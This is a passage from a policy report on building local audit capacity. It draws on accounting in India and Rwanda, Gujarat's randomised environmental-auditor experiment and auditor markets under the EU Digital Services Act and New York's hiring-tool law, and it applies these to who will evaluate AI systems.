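India has had a national accounting institute and its own exam since 1949. The institute has more than 400,000 members, including those who work in industry, and India has more than 100,000 accounting firms, according to Business Today's *Big Four gap* (2026). None of these firms rivals the Big Four, whose combined revenue in India, including consulting, was an estimated 510 to 520 billion rupees (about $5.4 billion) in the year to March 2026.

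Foreign firms can't sign audits in India, so the Big Four work through locally registered firms such as EY's affiliate SR Batliboi, as ThePrint explains. Indians do the audits and own the firms that sign them, and an Indian body sets the qualifying exam. But India lacks an audit network with its own name, methods and client relationships.

Indian law requires every company, however small, to have an audit, so thousands of local accountants can make a living close to their clients. But for decades the law also limited a partnership to 20 partners, and the profession's rules restricted advertising. The Accountant reports that fewer than 1% of Indian firms have more than ten partners. Business Today also blames limited access to capital and the conditions in government tenders for keeping firms small. From 2017 to 2022, the government gave the Big Four at least 305 consulting assignments, worth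 nearly 5 billion rupees.

India's rules on changing auditors don't particularly favour local firms. Under a 2013 law, listed companies and many others must replace their audit firm after at most ten years. This opens up contracts, but it also takes long-standing clients away from Indian firms. In the first big round, in 2017, Reliance Industries had to replace Deloitte's affiliate and two Indian firms, and it chose an EY affiliate and one Indian firm.

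The next big round of auditor changes is due on 1 April 2027. Grant Thornton's *Let's firm up for India's fab four* argues that the government should give Indian firms preference for state-owned companies' audits and make the largest companies hire two auditors jointly for five to ten years. Grant Thornton's Indian firm, which itself belongs to an international network, would be well placed to win that work. Grant Thornton also expected most well-run companies to choose their new auditors in the first half of 2026, so any reform now would probably come too late for this round.

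Prime Minister Narendra Modi has wanted Indian rivals to the Big Four since 2017, when he called on the profession to turn the "big four into big eight" by 2022 (Outlook Business, *PM Modi Wants Desi Big Four; What Will It Take?*). Little had happened by that deadline. *India moves to create domestic capacity to challenge hegemony of Big 4* (Unnikrishnan, 2025) traces the present effort to a committee set up on the Supreme Court's instructions, which reported in 2018 on how audit networks operate in India.

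In June 2025 India's government appointed another panel, led by the top official at the corporate affairs ministry. It considered letting accountants form firms with lawyers and other professionals, raise money more easily, advertise, and merge. Outlook Business' *Indian Govt’s Big Four Roadmap to Be Finalised by End of FY26* gave March 2026 as the target for finishing the plan. But later in 2026 The Accountant reported that the rules still didn't easily allow mixed partnerships and that officials were discussing how to regulate them.

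Meanwhile, the big networks have largely kept their position. In the year to March 2026, EY's group audited 187 listed companies, KPMG's 157 and Deloitte's 131, according to counts by the data company Prime Infobase that AskFuzz reproduces. EY and KPMG had gained clients and Deloitte had lost six. These figures don't show whether a large Indian firm would do better audits. The auditors who failed in the Satyam fraud were Indian accountants in Indian-registered firms, although the fraud is often cited as a reason to create a large Indian firm.

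### Rwanda started with very few accountants

Rwanda had a much more basic problem. The 1994 genocide killed or drove out many of its educated people, and for years afterwards the country had hardly any qualified accountants. Most of them were foreigners or had qualified abroad. A 2008 law created a national accounting institute. It started with roughly a hundred members and had around a thousand by the mid-2020s, in a country of about 14 million people.

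Rwanda chose to have its own exam, so it could decide what to test, but it depended on outsiders for expertise and money. An Irish accountancy body helped design the early syllabus and study materials, and donors including the World Bank and the British government paid for much of the building up of the institute. This was a middle way between Trinidad's imported exam and a wholly local one.

In 2011 the accountancy bodies of the East African Community eased the shortage by agreeing to recognise each other's qualifications, which made it easier for accountants from Kenya and Uganda to work in Rwanda. Employers could hire them while the institute was still training its first students. But Rwandan graduates also had to compete with people from countries where the profession was much older.

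The Big Four all have offices in Kigali, and banks and other large companies mostly use them. New local accountants have tended to work in those offices, in government or in small firms. The tenfold rise in membership is progress, but it is weak evidence of audit quality, and a new profession needs more time to produce many people who can lead an audit.

### What made the difference

The five histories look like this side by side. The entries are rough judgements.

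| | Trinidad and Tobago | Greece | China | India | Rwanda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market | Very small | Small | Very large | Large | Very small |
| State's power over foreign firms | Weak | Strong until the 1990s | Strong | Strong in law, seldom used | Weak |
| Compulsory demand | Mainly larger companies | Reserved for one body until 1992 | Listed and many other companies | Every company | Mainly larger companies |
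| Exams | British | Greek | Chinese | Indian | Rwandan, with foreign help |
| Donor money | Minor | Minor | Some, early on | Minor | Essential |
| Movement of accountants | Easy to leave | Free within the EU | Leaders came from Hong Kong | Many work abroad | Many came from neighbours |
| Time | British exam still in use 64 years after independence | 37 years of monopoly | 25 years from joint ventures to local control of votes | Own exam since 1949, no rival to the Big Four | Own institute for 18 years |

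The five cases can help rule out explanations for a country's success, but they can't establish what causes it. They were picked because they differ in interesting ways, and several conditions changed at once in each country. Chinese firms, for example, might have gained on the Big Four even without the 2012 rules, because thousands of Chinese companies listed their shares at home.

India has more qualified accountants than China, so a shortage of people can't explain why it lacks large audit firms of its own. Compulsory demand isn't enough to create them either. India requires more audits than almost any other country, and the result was a huge number of small firms below a few large networks, much as the economic models with two kinds of client would predict.

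Legal power over foreign firms matters only if a state is willing and able to use it. Because the Big Four badly wanted to stay in China, the government could demand that they change their leadership. If Rwanda had made the same demand, a firm could have closed its Kigali office and sent staff from Nairobi when a client needed them. Greece had a bigger market than Rwanda but had promised other countries to keep it open.

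Emigration is hard to judge because few comparable figures exist. It isn't always a loss, since a qualification that people can use abroad may attract more students, and some of those who leave come back. But a small country that pays for training and then loses its best graduates is subsidising richer countries. Trinidad's use of a British exam probably made it easier for its accountants to leave. India trains so many accountants that it can lose many and still have enough.

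China's process was slow even with a powerful state behind it. Macve writes that an international firm normally needs 20 to 30 years to hand a new office over to local leaders, because those leaders have to develop judgement that exams can't test. The government sped up the handover towards the end, but China still took 25 years from the first joint ventures to the 2017 deadline.

### Which of these methods could work for AI evaluation

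Most countries have very little to bargain with in frontier testing. China could reserve work for Chinese-qualified auditors because the companies that needed auditing were in China, whereas Rwanda has no frontier developers. Rwanda could block an American chatbot until a Rwandan team had tested it, but the developer might stay away.

Governments have more power over deployed systems, especially those they buy. A health ministry could require a locally led team to audit every hospital tool it pays for. India's experience suggests the ministry should review its tender conditions before writing a new law, because requiring bidders to have ten years of experience or a large turnover would exclude nearly every local evaluator.

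A ministry that has to hire a foreign firm could adapt China's method on a smaller scale. Chinese audit reports carry two signatures, one from a senior partner who oversees the work and one from someone closer to the daily audit. After the 2012 rules, many local accountants began as the second signatory and later became the first. An AI audit contract could name a local deputy for the first two audits and require that person to lead the third. A ministry doesn't need a market of China's size to negotiate that in one contract, although the foreign firm may charge more.

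AI evaluation has no exam as dominant as ACCA's, but one could emerge. ISACA, a US-based association of IT auditors, launched a credential in AI auditing in 2025. If foreign buyers start to expect that certificate or a similar one, small countries will find it as hard to replace as Trinidad found ACCA's. They could reasonably accept a foreign exam for statistics and testing methods and add a local exam on their own law, languages and social divisions. Neighbouring countries that have some of these in common could share the cost of the local exam and recognise each other's evaluators, as East African accountants do in their own profession.

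AI evaluators can also switch to foreign employers more easily than accountants can. An accountant who moves abroad usually has to learn new tax and company law, but someone who tests models in Nairobi can do the same work for a company in San Francisco without moving. Kenya would still collect their taxes, but the local audit team would lose an engineer.

### Can training keep up with AI?

Training that takes 20 years would be useless for much of AI evaluation, because the models would change many times before the first students finished. A fixed exam syllabus would also go out of date quickly. A course written around the chatbots of 2023 would be little help to someone testing agents in 2026, and the large accounting bodies can take years to revise their syllabuses.

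However, the best-known frontier evaluators were testing leading models within a year or two of being set up. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute started in 2023, and METR became an independent organisation the same year. They could move this quickly because London and the San Francisco area already had many machine-learning researchers to hire, and the British government also paid well by public-sector standards. A country with good university departments and some money could probably build a competent testing team in a few years too, though it might not get access to unreleased models.

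Auditing deployed systems requires some knowledge that is slow to acquire. An evaluator has to notice that a hospital's death records look too tidy, or that a welfare office has stopped entering cases it expects to lose. AI agents can already do much of the statistical work, which makes this experience more important. But countries don't have to develop it from scratch, since they have doctors, social workers, labour inspectors and national audit offices. Rwanda couldn't turn a nurse into a chartered accountant in a year, but a nurse who knows how a ward fills in its records could help an AI audit team almost immediately.

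That suggests training mixed teams, with short technical courses that teachers revise every year and longer apprenticeships in investigation. The technical courses could cover subjects that change slowly, such as sampling, experimental design and how to tell a real difference from noise. Someone would still have to give the teams enough audits to learn from, because a graduate who audits one system and then waits three years for the next donor contract won't learn to lead an audit.

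## Experiments on who chooses and pays the auditor

A well-trained auditor may still write what the client wants to read. When an audit is wrong, outsiders can rarely tell whether the auditor lacked the skill or the incentive to do it properly. The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how industrial plants got their environmental auditors, then had other people repeat the auditors' measurements (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

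### Gujarat's auditors before the experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to get an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney smoke, and report to the state pollution board. Each audit team had to have four members, with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and needed a new certificate from the board every two years.

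Audit prices suggest that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time). Plants under the old system reported paying 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. Auditors known for leniency attracted clients, and could charge less than honest competitors because inventing a reading costs nothing.

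### How the experiment worked

Just before the 2009 audit season, the researchers randomly divided the eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, into two groups. After they removed plants that turned out not to need an audit, 473 remained. The old system continued for 240 of these, and the other 233 got a new one:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random from the certified firms that had volunteered. Firms with more audit teams got more plants. A plant couldn't choose its auditor or dismiss it.
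2. A central pool of money, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

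Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants that were still under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare false reporting in the two groups.

### What the auditors reported

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for dust and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it. The rechecks found 59% of plants above the limit. The table gives the share of readings within the limit for all the pollutants, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

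| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to rechecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 28.8 | 5.4 |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new system. This is strong evidence that the firms already had the skill to report more accurately, so better auditors don't explain the change. The comparison is less conclusive when it also uses the rechecks to allow for differences in actual pollution, because the sample is much smaller.

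About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' research network, J-PAL, reports a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. But Duflo and colleagues found a clear reduction only in water pollution, and a few very dirty plants account for much of the average effect. When the economists capped the highest 1% of readings, the average effect fell by nearly half, though they had good reason to think those readings were real.

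### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because every plant under the new system got all of them. There were too few plants to test each change separately. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. If auditors got higher fees but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some rechecks.

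Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had an effect. When it began, reported pollution in plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. But the researchers introduced the bonus for all of these plants at the same time, so something else that changed that season could explain the rise. The rechecks may also have had their own effect, since audit firms whose work had recently been rechecked reported more accurately even in plants under the old system.

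Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of who chooses the auditor. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) varied who could hire and fire auditors and measured how often the auditors compromised their independence. They did so significantly less often when investors had this power instead of managers. The stakes in a laboratory are small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real audits, but the result suggests that who chooses the auditor matters by itself. The result is harder to apply to a hospital AI tool, because patients have no practical way to choose an evaluator together, and whoever chooses for them may care less about what the evaluation finds.

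### What Gujarat kept

Gujarat adopted the parts of the reform that were easiest to run. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the pollution board approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012, but it needed the High Court's consent and couldn't start until 2015. (3ie helped fund the experiment.) Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can influence who audits a plant. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that someone would also check the auditors' work. But in 2019 board officials were still reading the reports themselves, and nobody was repeating measurements on site.

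If the researchers are right that the parts depend on each other, Gujarat may have lost much of the benefit by leaving out the rechecks. Nobody seems to have measured false reporting under the system it kept. *Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat* (2022), a review by India's national auditor (CAG), reports that the public can't see the environmental information, so outsiders can't easily measure it themselves.

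Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the reform but didn't adopt it. Neither already had third-party auditors to assign. India's national Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) now require random assignment, but they leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits done "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company. Enforcement may also be weak, since nearly one in five posts at the central pollution board was vacant in May 2025, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

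### A clearinghouse for AI evaluators

Under the AI companies' December pledge to the White House, each company will hire its own auditor, as in Gujarat's old system, but without the legal duty to be audited. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a US federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, help to fund them and assign them to audits, which is closer to Gujarat's new system.

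| | Gujarat experiment | Gujarat since 2015 | Proposed AI clearinghouse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may audit | Firms certified by the board | Firms certified by the board | Accredited firms |
| Who picks the auditor | Researchers, at random | Software, at random | The clearinghouse, as a neutral intermediary |
| Source of the money | Central pool raised for the study | Plants, at a fixed price | Opt-in industry fees |
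| Check on the auditor | Repeat measurements of 20% of readings | Officials read the reports | Government oversight of audit firms |

Gujarat's results support taking the choice of auditor away from the company, but only as part of a package that included repeating auditors' tests. They don't show that it would work if overseers only read the audit firms' reports. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund under an independent administrator. It also warns that money alone isn't enough and recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks the work.

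A clearinghouse could also make it easier for small evaluators to compete. In DeAngelo's model, small firms are more tempted than large ones to please a client. That temptation is much weaker if the client can't take its business elsewhere. An accredited newcomer in Nairobi would also get work without first having to build a reputation. But if the clearinghouse assigned work according to each firm's number of teams, as in Gujarat, the largest evaluators would still do most of it.

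Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* makes a rival proposal, arguing that licensed verifiers competing for clients will produce a race to the top. In Gujarat, certified auditors competed mainly on price and leniency, although the researchers found some evidence that plants paid more for auditors with a reputation for accuracy. A race to the top is more likely if customers or insurers punish companies that choose lenient verifiers.

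### Can anyone recheck an AI evaluation?

Rechecks worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment. Some audits of deployed AI systems are easier to repeat. A second evaluator with the same records can recalculate a hiring tool's pass rates or recount the cases a hospital tool missed, and should get exactly the same numbers. That evaluator would still need some records that didn't come through the vendor.

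Evaluators often have no agreed true value against which to check a frontier model's results. Suppose one team gets a model to break into a practice network in 12% of attempts, and a second team with better tools gets the same model to succeed in 30%. The first team reported truthfully, but the difference would count as an error under an accuracy bonus like Gujarat's. Evaluators might then copy whatever methods they expected the checkers to use, which would make the results more consistent but not more accurate. The bonus would need to reward a team for finding a dangerous ability that the other had missed.

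Planted faults could provide a true value to compare with an evaluator's report. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires the inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a developer could train a hidden fault into a copy of its model, and the clearinghouse could give that copy to an evaluator without mentioning the fault. The clearinghouse would then learn whether the evaluator finds and reports this kind of fault. If the evaluator didn't report it, the clearinghouse wouldn't know whether the evaluator had failed to find it or had concealed it. The method works only if the developer doesn't tip off the evaluator, and it can't test for dangers that nobody has thought of.

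Many evaluations also end in a judgement, such as whether a company's safeguards are good enough. A second expert may review the same evidence and reasonably disagree, so it would be more sensible to check whether the evaluator ran the tests it described and reported all the results.

### The pool and its administrator

Random assignment needs enough qualified evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, and more volunteered for the new system than the researchers could use. In frontier testing, developers repeatedly name only four private organisations, and these specialise in different hazards. If only two can test for biological risk, a developer has an even chance of getting the one it would have chosen anyway. If only one can, random assignment doesn't change who does the testing, although the evaluator would still benefit from a fixed fee and protection from dismissal.

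Small neighbouring countries could share a pool of evaluators for deployed systems, much as East African accountants recognise each other's qualifications. Each assignment would probably have to last several years, because an evaluator needs time to learn how a hospital or welfare office keeps its records. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for the same reason.

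Whoever decides which evaluators belong in the pool has a lot of power. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk. A government could use such complaints to exclude evaluators it dislikes. Even a neutral rule can shut out newcomers. For example, Tech Policy Press suggests requiring a record of successful "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), but few evaluators in developing economies have had the chance to build such a record.

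The administrators in the experiment were outside researchers with no stake in the plants. A health ministry that ran a pool of evaluators for hospital tools might have chosen and paid for those tools, so a bad report could embarrass it. Software like Gujarat's would stop the ministry from picking a lenient evaluator for a particular tool, but not from accrediting only lenient ones. The Federation of American Scientists itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made US agencies less independent, which is also a risk for a federal clearinghouse.

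Accurate reports help only if someone acts on them. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat probably cleaned up because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them. About a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off in the year before the experiment. A ministry could stop paying for a hospital tool that fails its audit. A clearinghouse that depends on opt-in fees has less power, because a developer that expects a bad report may stop paying. Even in Gujarat, where the law required audits, about 30% of the plants filed no report in a typical year, though some said the rule didn't apply to them.

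## Who was hired when outside audits became compulsory

Plants in Gujarat had to use auditors that the state pollution board had certified. Lawmakers in Europe and New York have since required outside audits of online platforms, hiring tools and companies' sustainability reports, and have mostly given companies more freedom to choose their auditors. The auditors these companies chose are a useful guide to who might be hired for compulsory AI audits.

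### Online platforms in the European Union

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow the Act's rules on matters such as illegal content, advertising and the safety of children. They must also assess "systemic risks", including those from the algorithms that choose what users see, and the auditor has to check that assessment. The Act bars auditors that have recently sold related consulting to the company they would audit, but no public body approves auditors in advance.

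Nineteen services published their first audit reports in late 2024, and 23 published reports a year later.

| Owner or platform | Services | 2024 auditor | 2025 auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Maps, Play, Search, Shopping, YouTube | EY | EY |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram | EY | EY |
| Apple | App Store | EY | EY |
| Pinterest | Pinterest | EY | EY |
| Snap | Snapchat | EY | EY |
| Microsoft | Bing, LinkedIn | Deloitte | Deloitte |
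| Booking.com | Booking.com | Deloitte | Deloitte |
| Zalando | Zalando | Deloitte | Deloitte |
| Amazon | Amazon Store | KPMG | KPMG |
| TikTok | TikTok | KPMG | KPMG |
| Alibaba | AliExpress | KPMG | Changed, new firm not identified |
| X | X | FTI Consulting | BDO |
| Wikimedia | Wikipedia | Holistic AI | Holistic AI |
| Shein | Shein | – | Deloitte |
| Pornhub | Pornhub | – | FTI Consulting |
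| Stripchat, XVideos | One each | – | Not identified |
| Temu, XNXX | One each | – | No report by December 2025 |

The 2025 column relies partly on *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), which reports that only X and AliExpress among the original 19 services changed auditors. SHEIN's *Digital Services Act* page names Deloitte as its auditor. The Pornhub entry is an inference from *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), which says that Pornhub's auditor, FTI, found it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The third round was still coming out in December 2026, so it's too early to calculate shares for it.

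| Auditor | Legal home | Audits, 2024 | Audits, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EY | UK | 10 | 10 |
| Deloitte | UK | 4 | 5 |
| KPMG | UK | 3 | 2 |
| FTI Consulting | US | 1 | 1 |
| Holistic AI | UK | 1 | 1 |
| BDO | UK | 0 | 1 |
| Not identified | – | 0 | 3 |
| **Four-firm share** | | 95% | 78–91% |
| **HHI** | | 3,518 | 2,552–3,800 |

The ranges for 2025 cover every possibility for the three unidentified auditors. The HHI among the original 19 services was between 3,407 and 3,961 in 2025, so concentration did not fall much in that group, and any overall fall came from the services added later.

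Counting services exaggerates EY's lead, because Google probably made one decision for five of its services. Counting each owner once gives 13 clients in 2024, a four-firm share of 92% and an HHI of 2,663, which is still far above the American threshold of 1,800.

Almost all the auditors have their legal home in Britain, but this makes the market look more British than it is. The global bodies of EY, Deloitte and KPMG are British companies, while their member firms work all over the world. X's two auditors both worked from London, although one of them, FTI, is American. The Chinese-owned platforms with a known auditor (TikTok, Shein and, in 2024, AliExpress) all hired one of the Big Four. No auditor from a developing economy appears in either year.

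Seven of the 13 clients, which run 13 of the 19 services, hired their financial auditor for their DSA audits. EY audits the accounts of Google's parent company, Meta, Apple, Pinterest and Snap, and Deloitte audits those of Microsoft and Booking.com's parent company. Amazon is an exception, with EY auditing its accounts and KPMG doing its DSA audit. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* also notes these existing relationships. The accounting networks may therefore have won most of this work without competing very hard for it.

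The choice of standard also suited the accounting firms. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025), 17 of the first 19 audits used ISAE 3000, the accountants' international standard for assurance work other than financial audits. The two exceptions were the audits by FTI and Holistic AI.

### What the platform auditors tested

According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), auditors gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall opinion in 2025. A platform can get one for failing only a few of its duties. Across individual duties, 79% of the opinions were positive, 15% positive with comments and 6% negative. Platforms most often failed in telling people who had reported illegal content what the platform had decided and how to appeal, a duty on which 43% of the opinions were negative. KPMG audits platforms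 itself and ends its analysis with a list of staff to contact, so it benefits if platforms think they need help.

The auditors did much less to test algorithms. EY inspected the documents and code of YouTube's recommender system, which chooses videos for each user, and confirmed that its main parameters matched the public description. That check doesn't reveal whether the system steers children towards harmful videos. EY's report also gives no opinion or assurance on how the algorithms are designed, operated or monitored. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found similar disclaimers in reports by KPMG and Deloitte.

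In 2025 no platform got a negative opinion on the specific rules for recommender systems. In 2024 the rate of negative opinions was between 13% and 25%, depending on the rule. This is progress on disclosure, but the rules mainly require platforms to describe their recommender systems and to offer an option that doesn't use profiling, so a platform can comply and still have a harmful system.

Holznagel also found that auditors avoided interpreting the law. EY's contract with Meta excluded legal interpretation, so EY used Meta's definitions where the law was vague. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook interpreted this as a 24-hour block after seven violations in a year. EY checked whether Facebook followed that definition, but didn't discuss in its report whether seven was a reasonable number.

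Different auditors can pass very different practices. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how eight platforms let influencers declare paid content. All eight passed, although their auditors interpreted the duty differently and some tested compliance more rigorously than others.

### X changes its auditor

FTI's 2024 audit of X was stricter than most, and gave the only negative opinions on systemic risk in the first round of audits. The European Commission was already investigating X. EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong to an industry group that says auditors should often withhold a conclusion on duties under investigation, because the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties for this reason. FTI, which isn't in the group, reached conclusions about X despite the investigation.

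X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and then hired BDO. BDO's *Independent Service Auditor's Report* (2025) followed the industry guidance, so X no longer received a negative opinion on those duties. Albert suggests that X chose an auditor it could expect to withhold judgement. This fits the pattern in Gujarat, where auditors known for leniency attracted clients, but X may have had other reasons, such as price. According to KPMG, X also received a negative overall opinion in 2025 because of the number of investigations.

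Some platforms keep a critical auditor. Pornhub appears to have kept FTI after the first finding that Pornhub didn't protect minors. Wikimedia now faces the same choice. Holistic AI gave Wikipedia no negative opinions in 2024, but 23% of its opinions in 2025 were negative, the highest share of any service. (Holistic AI judged whole articles of the law at once, which may inflate that figure.) If Wikimedia and Pornhub keep or drop these auditors over the next several years, that would be better evidence of how platforms treat critical auditors than X's one decision.

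### Hiring tools in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 led companies to hire a different group of auditors. Since July 2023, employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city have needed a bias audit of the tool that is no more than a year old, and they must publish a summary of it. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, race and combinations of the two, such as Black women. Anyone who exercises objective judgement and has no stake in the tool or its users can do the audit. There is no licence, exam or register of auditors.

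HireVue, which sells video interviews and tests, hired DCI Consulting, which has long done statistical work on employment discrimination. Eightfold, which matches candidates to jobs, hired BABL AI. Holistic AI and Warden AI, two other AI specialists, also sell these audits. The Big Four have been much less visible. Nobody has a full list of the audits, so there is no reliable way to calculate market shares.

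There are several plausible reasons for the specialists' success:

- The calculation was familiar to them. American employers have compared selection rates between groups since the 1970s to check for discrimination, so firms like DCI had the staff and methods before the law existed.
- A summary of selection rates doesn't require an accountant's opinion. Large accounting firms would have had little advantage from their standards or their systems for reviewing evidence.
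- The fees were probably too small to interest them. A software vendor can commission one audit that many employers then use, and the law's fines start at no more than $500 for a first violation.
- The Big Four also advise companies on hiring and personnel software, which might have ruled them out for some clients.

Few employers published audits under the law. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (about 5% of the employers) and 13 of the required notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and an employer can decide for itself that its tool doesn't. Some may not use such tools. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer with nothing posted is obeying the law or ignoring it, which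 is the problem the title refers to.

New York State's comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years, and the city's helpline had misrouted three quarters of the comptroller's test calls about hiring tools. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

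Weak enforcement probably also limited the specialists' growth. If most of the 391 employers had needed an audit, firms like BABL AI would have had to hire quickly, and some employers might have turned to accounting networks with spare staff. New York therefore shows who gets the work when demand is low, but it is weaker evidence of who would get it if the city enforced the law.

### Sustainability reports

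The market for checking companies' reports on matters such as carbon emissions and working conditions is larger, and accountants compete in it with engineering and certification companies. *The State of Play*, a series by IFAC and two other accountancy bodies, tracks this market across about 1,400 of the largest companies in 22 economies. Accounting firms did 63% of the assurance work in 2019 and 58% in 2022.

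Countries vary widely around this average. Accounting firms do nearly all of this work in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, but only a small part of it in the United States and South Korea. The series includes developing economies such as Brazil, India and Mexico, but covers only the 50 or 100 largest companies in each. These companies often have foreign investors and may already use a Big Four auditor, so their choices are weak evidence of whom a medium-sized Indian or Mexican company would hire.

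In Britain, the Big Four's share of sustainability assurance for FTSE 350 companies grew from 33% in 2019 to 40% in the latest review by the audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published in early 2025, Board Agenda reports. That is well below their 97% share of FTSE 100 financial audits. Most of the rest of the assurance work went to companies such as Bureau Veritas, a French inspection company, and ERM Certification Services.

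The regulator suggests that companies chose the Big Four because they already worked with them, trusted their reputation, and thought using one firm for both kinds of audit would be efficient. New EU rules on sustainability reports may also have helped the Big Four, because large companies wanted a firm that could handle complicated requirements in several countries. Large networks can also more easily afford to risk money on a new service. Forvis Mazars, a smaller rival, told the regulator that such an investment was "to a degree, a gamble" while British rules remained uncertain.

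Letting other providers compete with accounting firms doesn't necessarily bring them much work. For years, France let companies use any accredited verifier for their sustainability statements, but accounting firms got accredited too and kept nearly all the large clients. The newer EU rules let each member state decide whether to admit accredited verifiers from outside accounting. In the United States, where sustainability assurance has mostly been voluntary, engineering and certification companies do most of the work.

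Large German companies mostly used accounting firms even while assurance was voluntary, so a legal requirement does not fully explain why companies choose them. Habit and existing relationships may matter as much as the law.

India is the most relevant case for other developing economies. Its securities regulator began requiring assurance of key sustainability figures for the 150 largest listed companies in 2023–24, and it allows firms that aren't accountants to do the work. In 2025 it let companies choose a lighter "assessment" instead. Opening the market helped foreign firms as well as local ones, since Bureau Veritas, the Norwegian company DNV and the Swiss company SGS all have large Indian operations. Like the Big Four, they can send Indian staff to an Indian factory, though their owners and methods are foreign.

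### The accounting firms move into AI

The Big Four have treated AI as the next market of this kind. *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025), in the Financial Times, reported that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing AI assurance services in June 2025. PwC said it already checked clients' chatbots for accuracy and bias, and it has since launched a service called Assurance for AI. These descriptions come from the firms themselves, which don't publish their reports in a form that would let outsiders judge the work.

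EY was more cautious. Its UK head of technology risk, Pragasen Morgan, told Kissin that none of the four firms was ready to give complete assurance on an AI model. He said models change and don't always react in the same way, and a firm could face large claims if a product it had approved went wrong.

No auditor gives complete assurance on a company's accounts either, so this was a very high standard. The DSA audits suggest how an accounting firm could sell an opinion on AI much sooner, by examining the company's procedures and a few specific claims and excluding the algorithm's behaviour. Such a report might be accurate and useful to a client, but a reader who saw only the firm's name could easily think someone had tested the model.

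American accountants can now offer a package that includes some testing. Their professional body, the AICPA, has joined with AIUC, a start-up that certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them. The package Desai describes combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC's certificate. In the examination, a licensed accounting firm reports on a company's controls over matters such as security. The certificate involves technical tests of an AI agent, repeated every quarter.

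The package may help spread AI assurance, because many software companies already buy SOC 2 reports. It also guarantees accountants a role, since only they can sign the SOC 2 part. Specialists could do the technical tests as partners or subcontractors. Desai, whose firm sells such assurance, calls the package a promising step, but no public evidence yet shows how many faults the tests find. If insurers pay for damage when a certified agent fails, they have a reason to want strict tests. That incentive is weaker if AIUC earns more from selling certificates than it loses from bad ones.

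### What seems to decide who gets the work

The three kinds of audit differ in several ways at once.

| | Large platforms | Hiring tools | Sustainability reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical client | Very large, often global | Software vendors and employers of all sizes | Large listed companies |
| Work | Dozens of legal duties | One set of statistics | Figures and procedures across a company |
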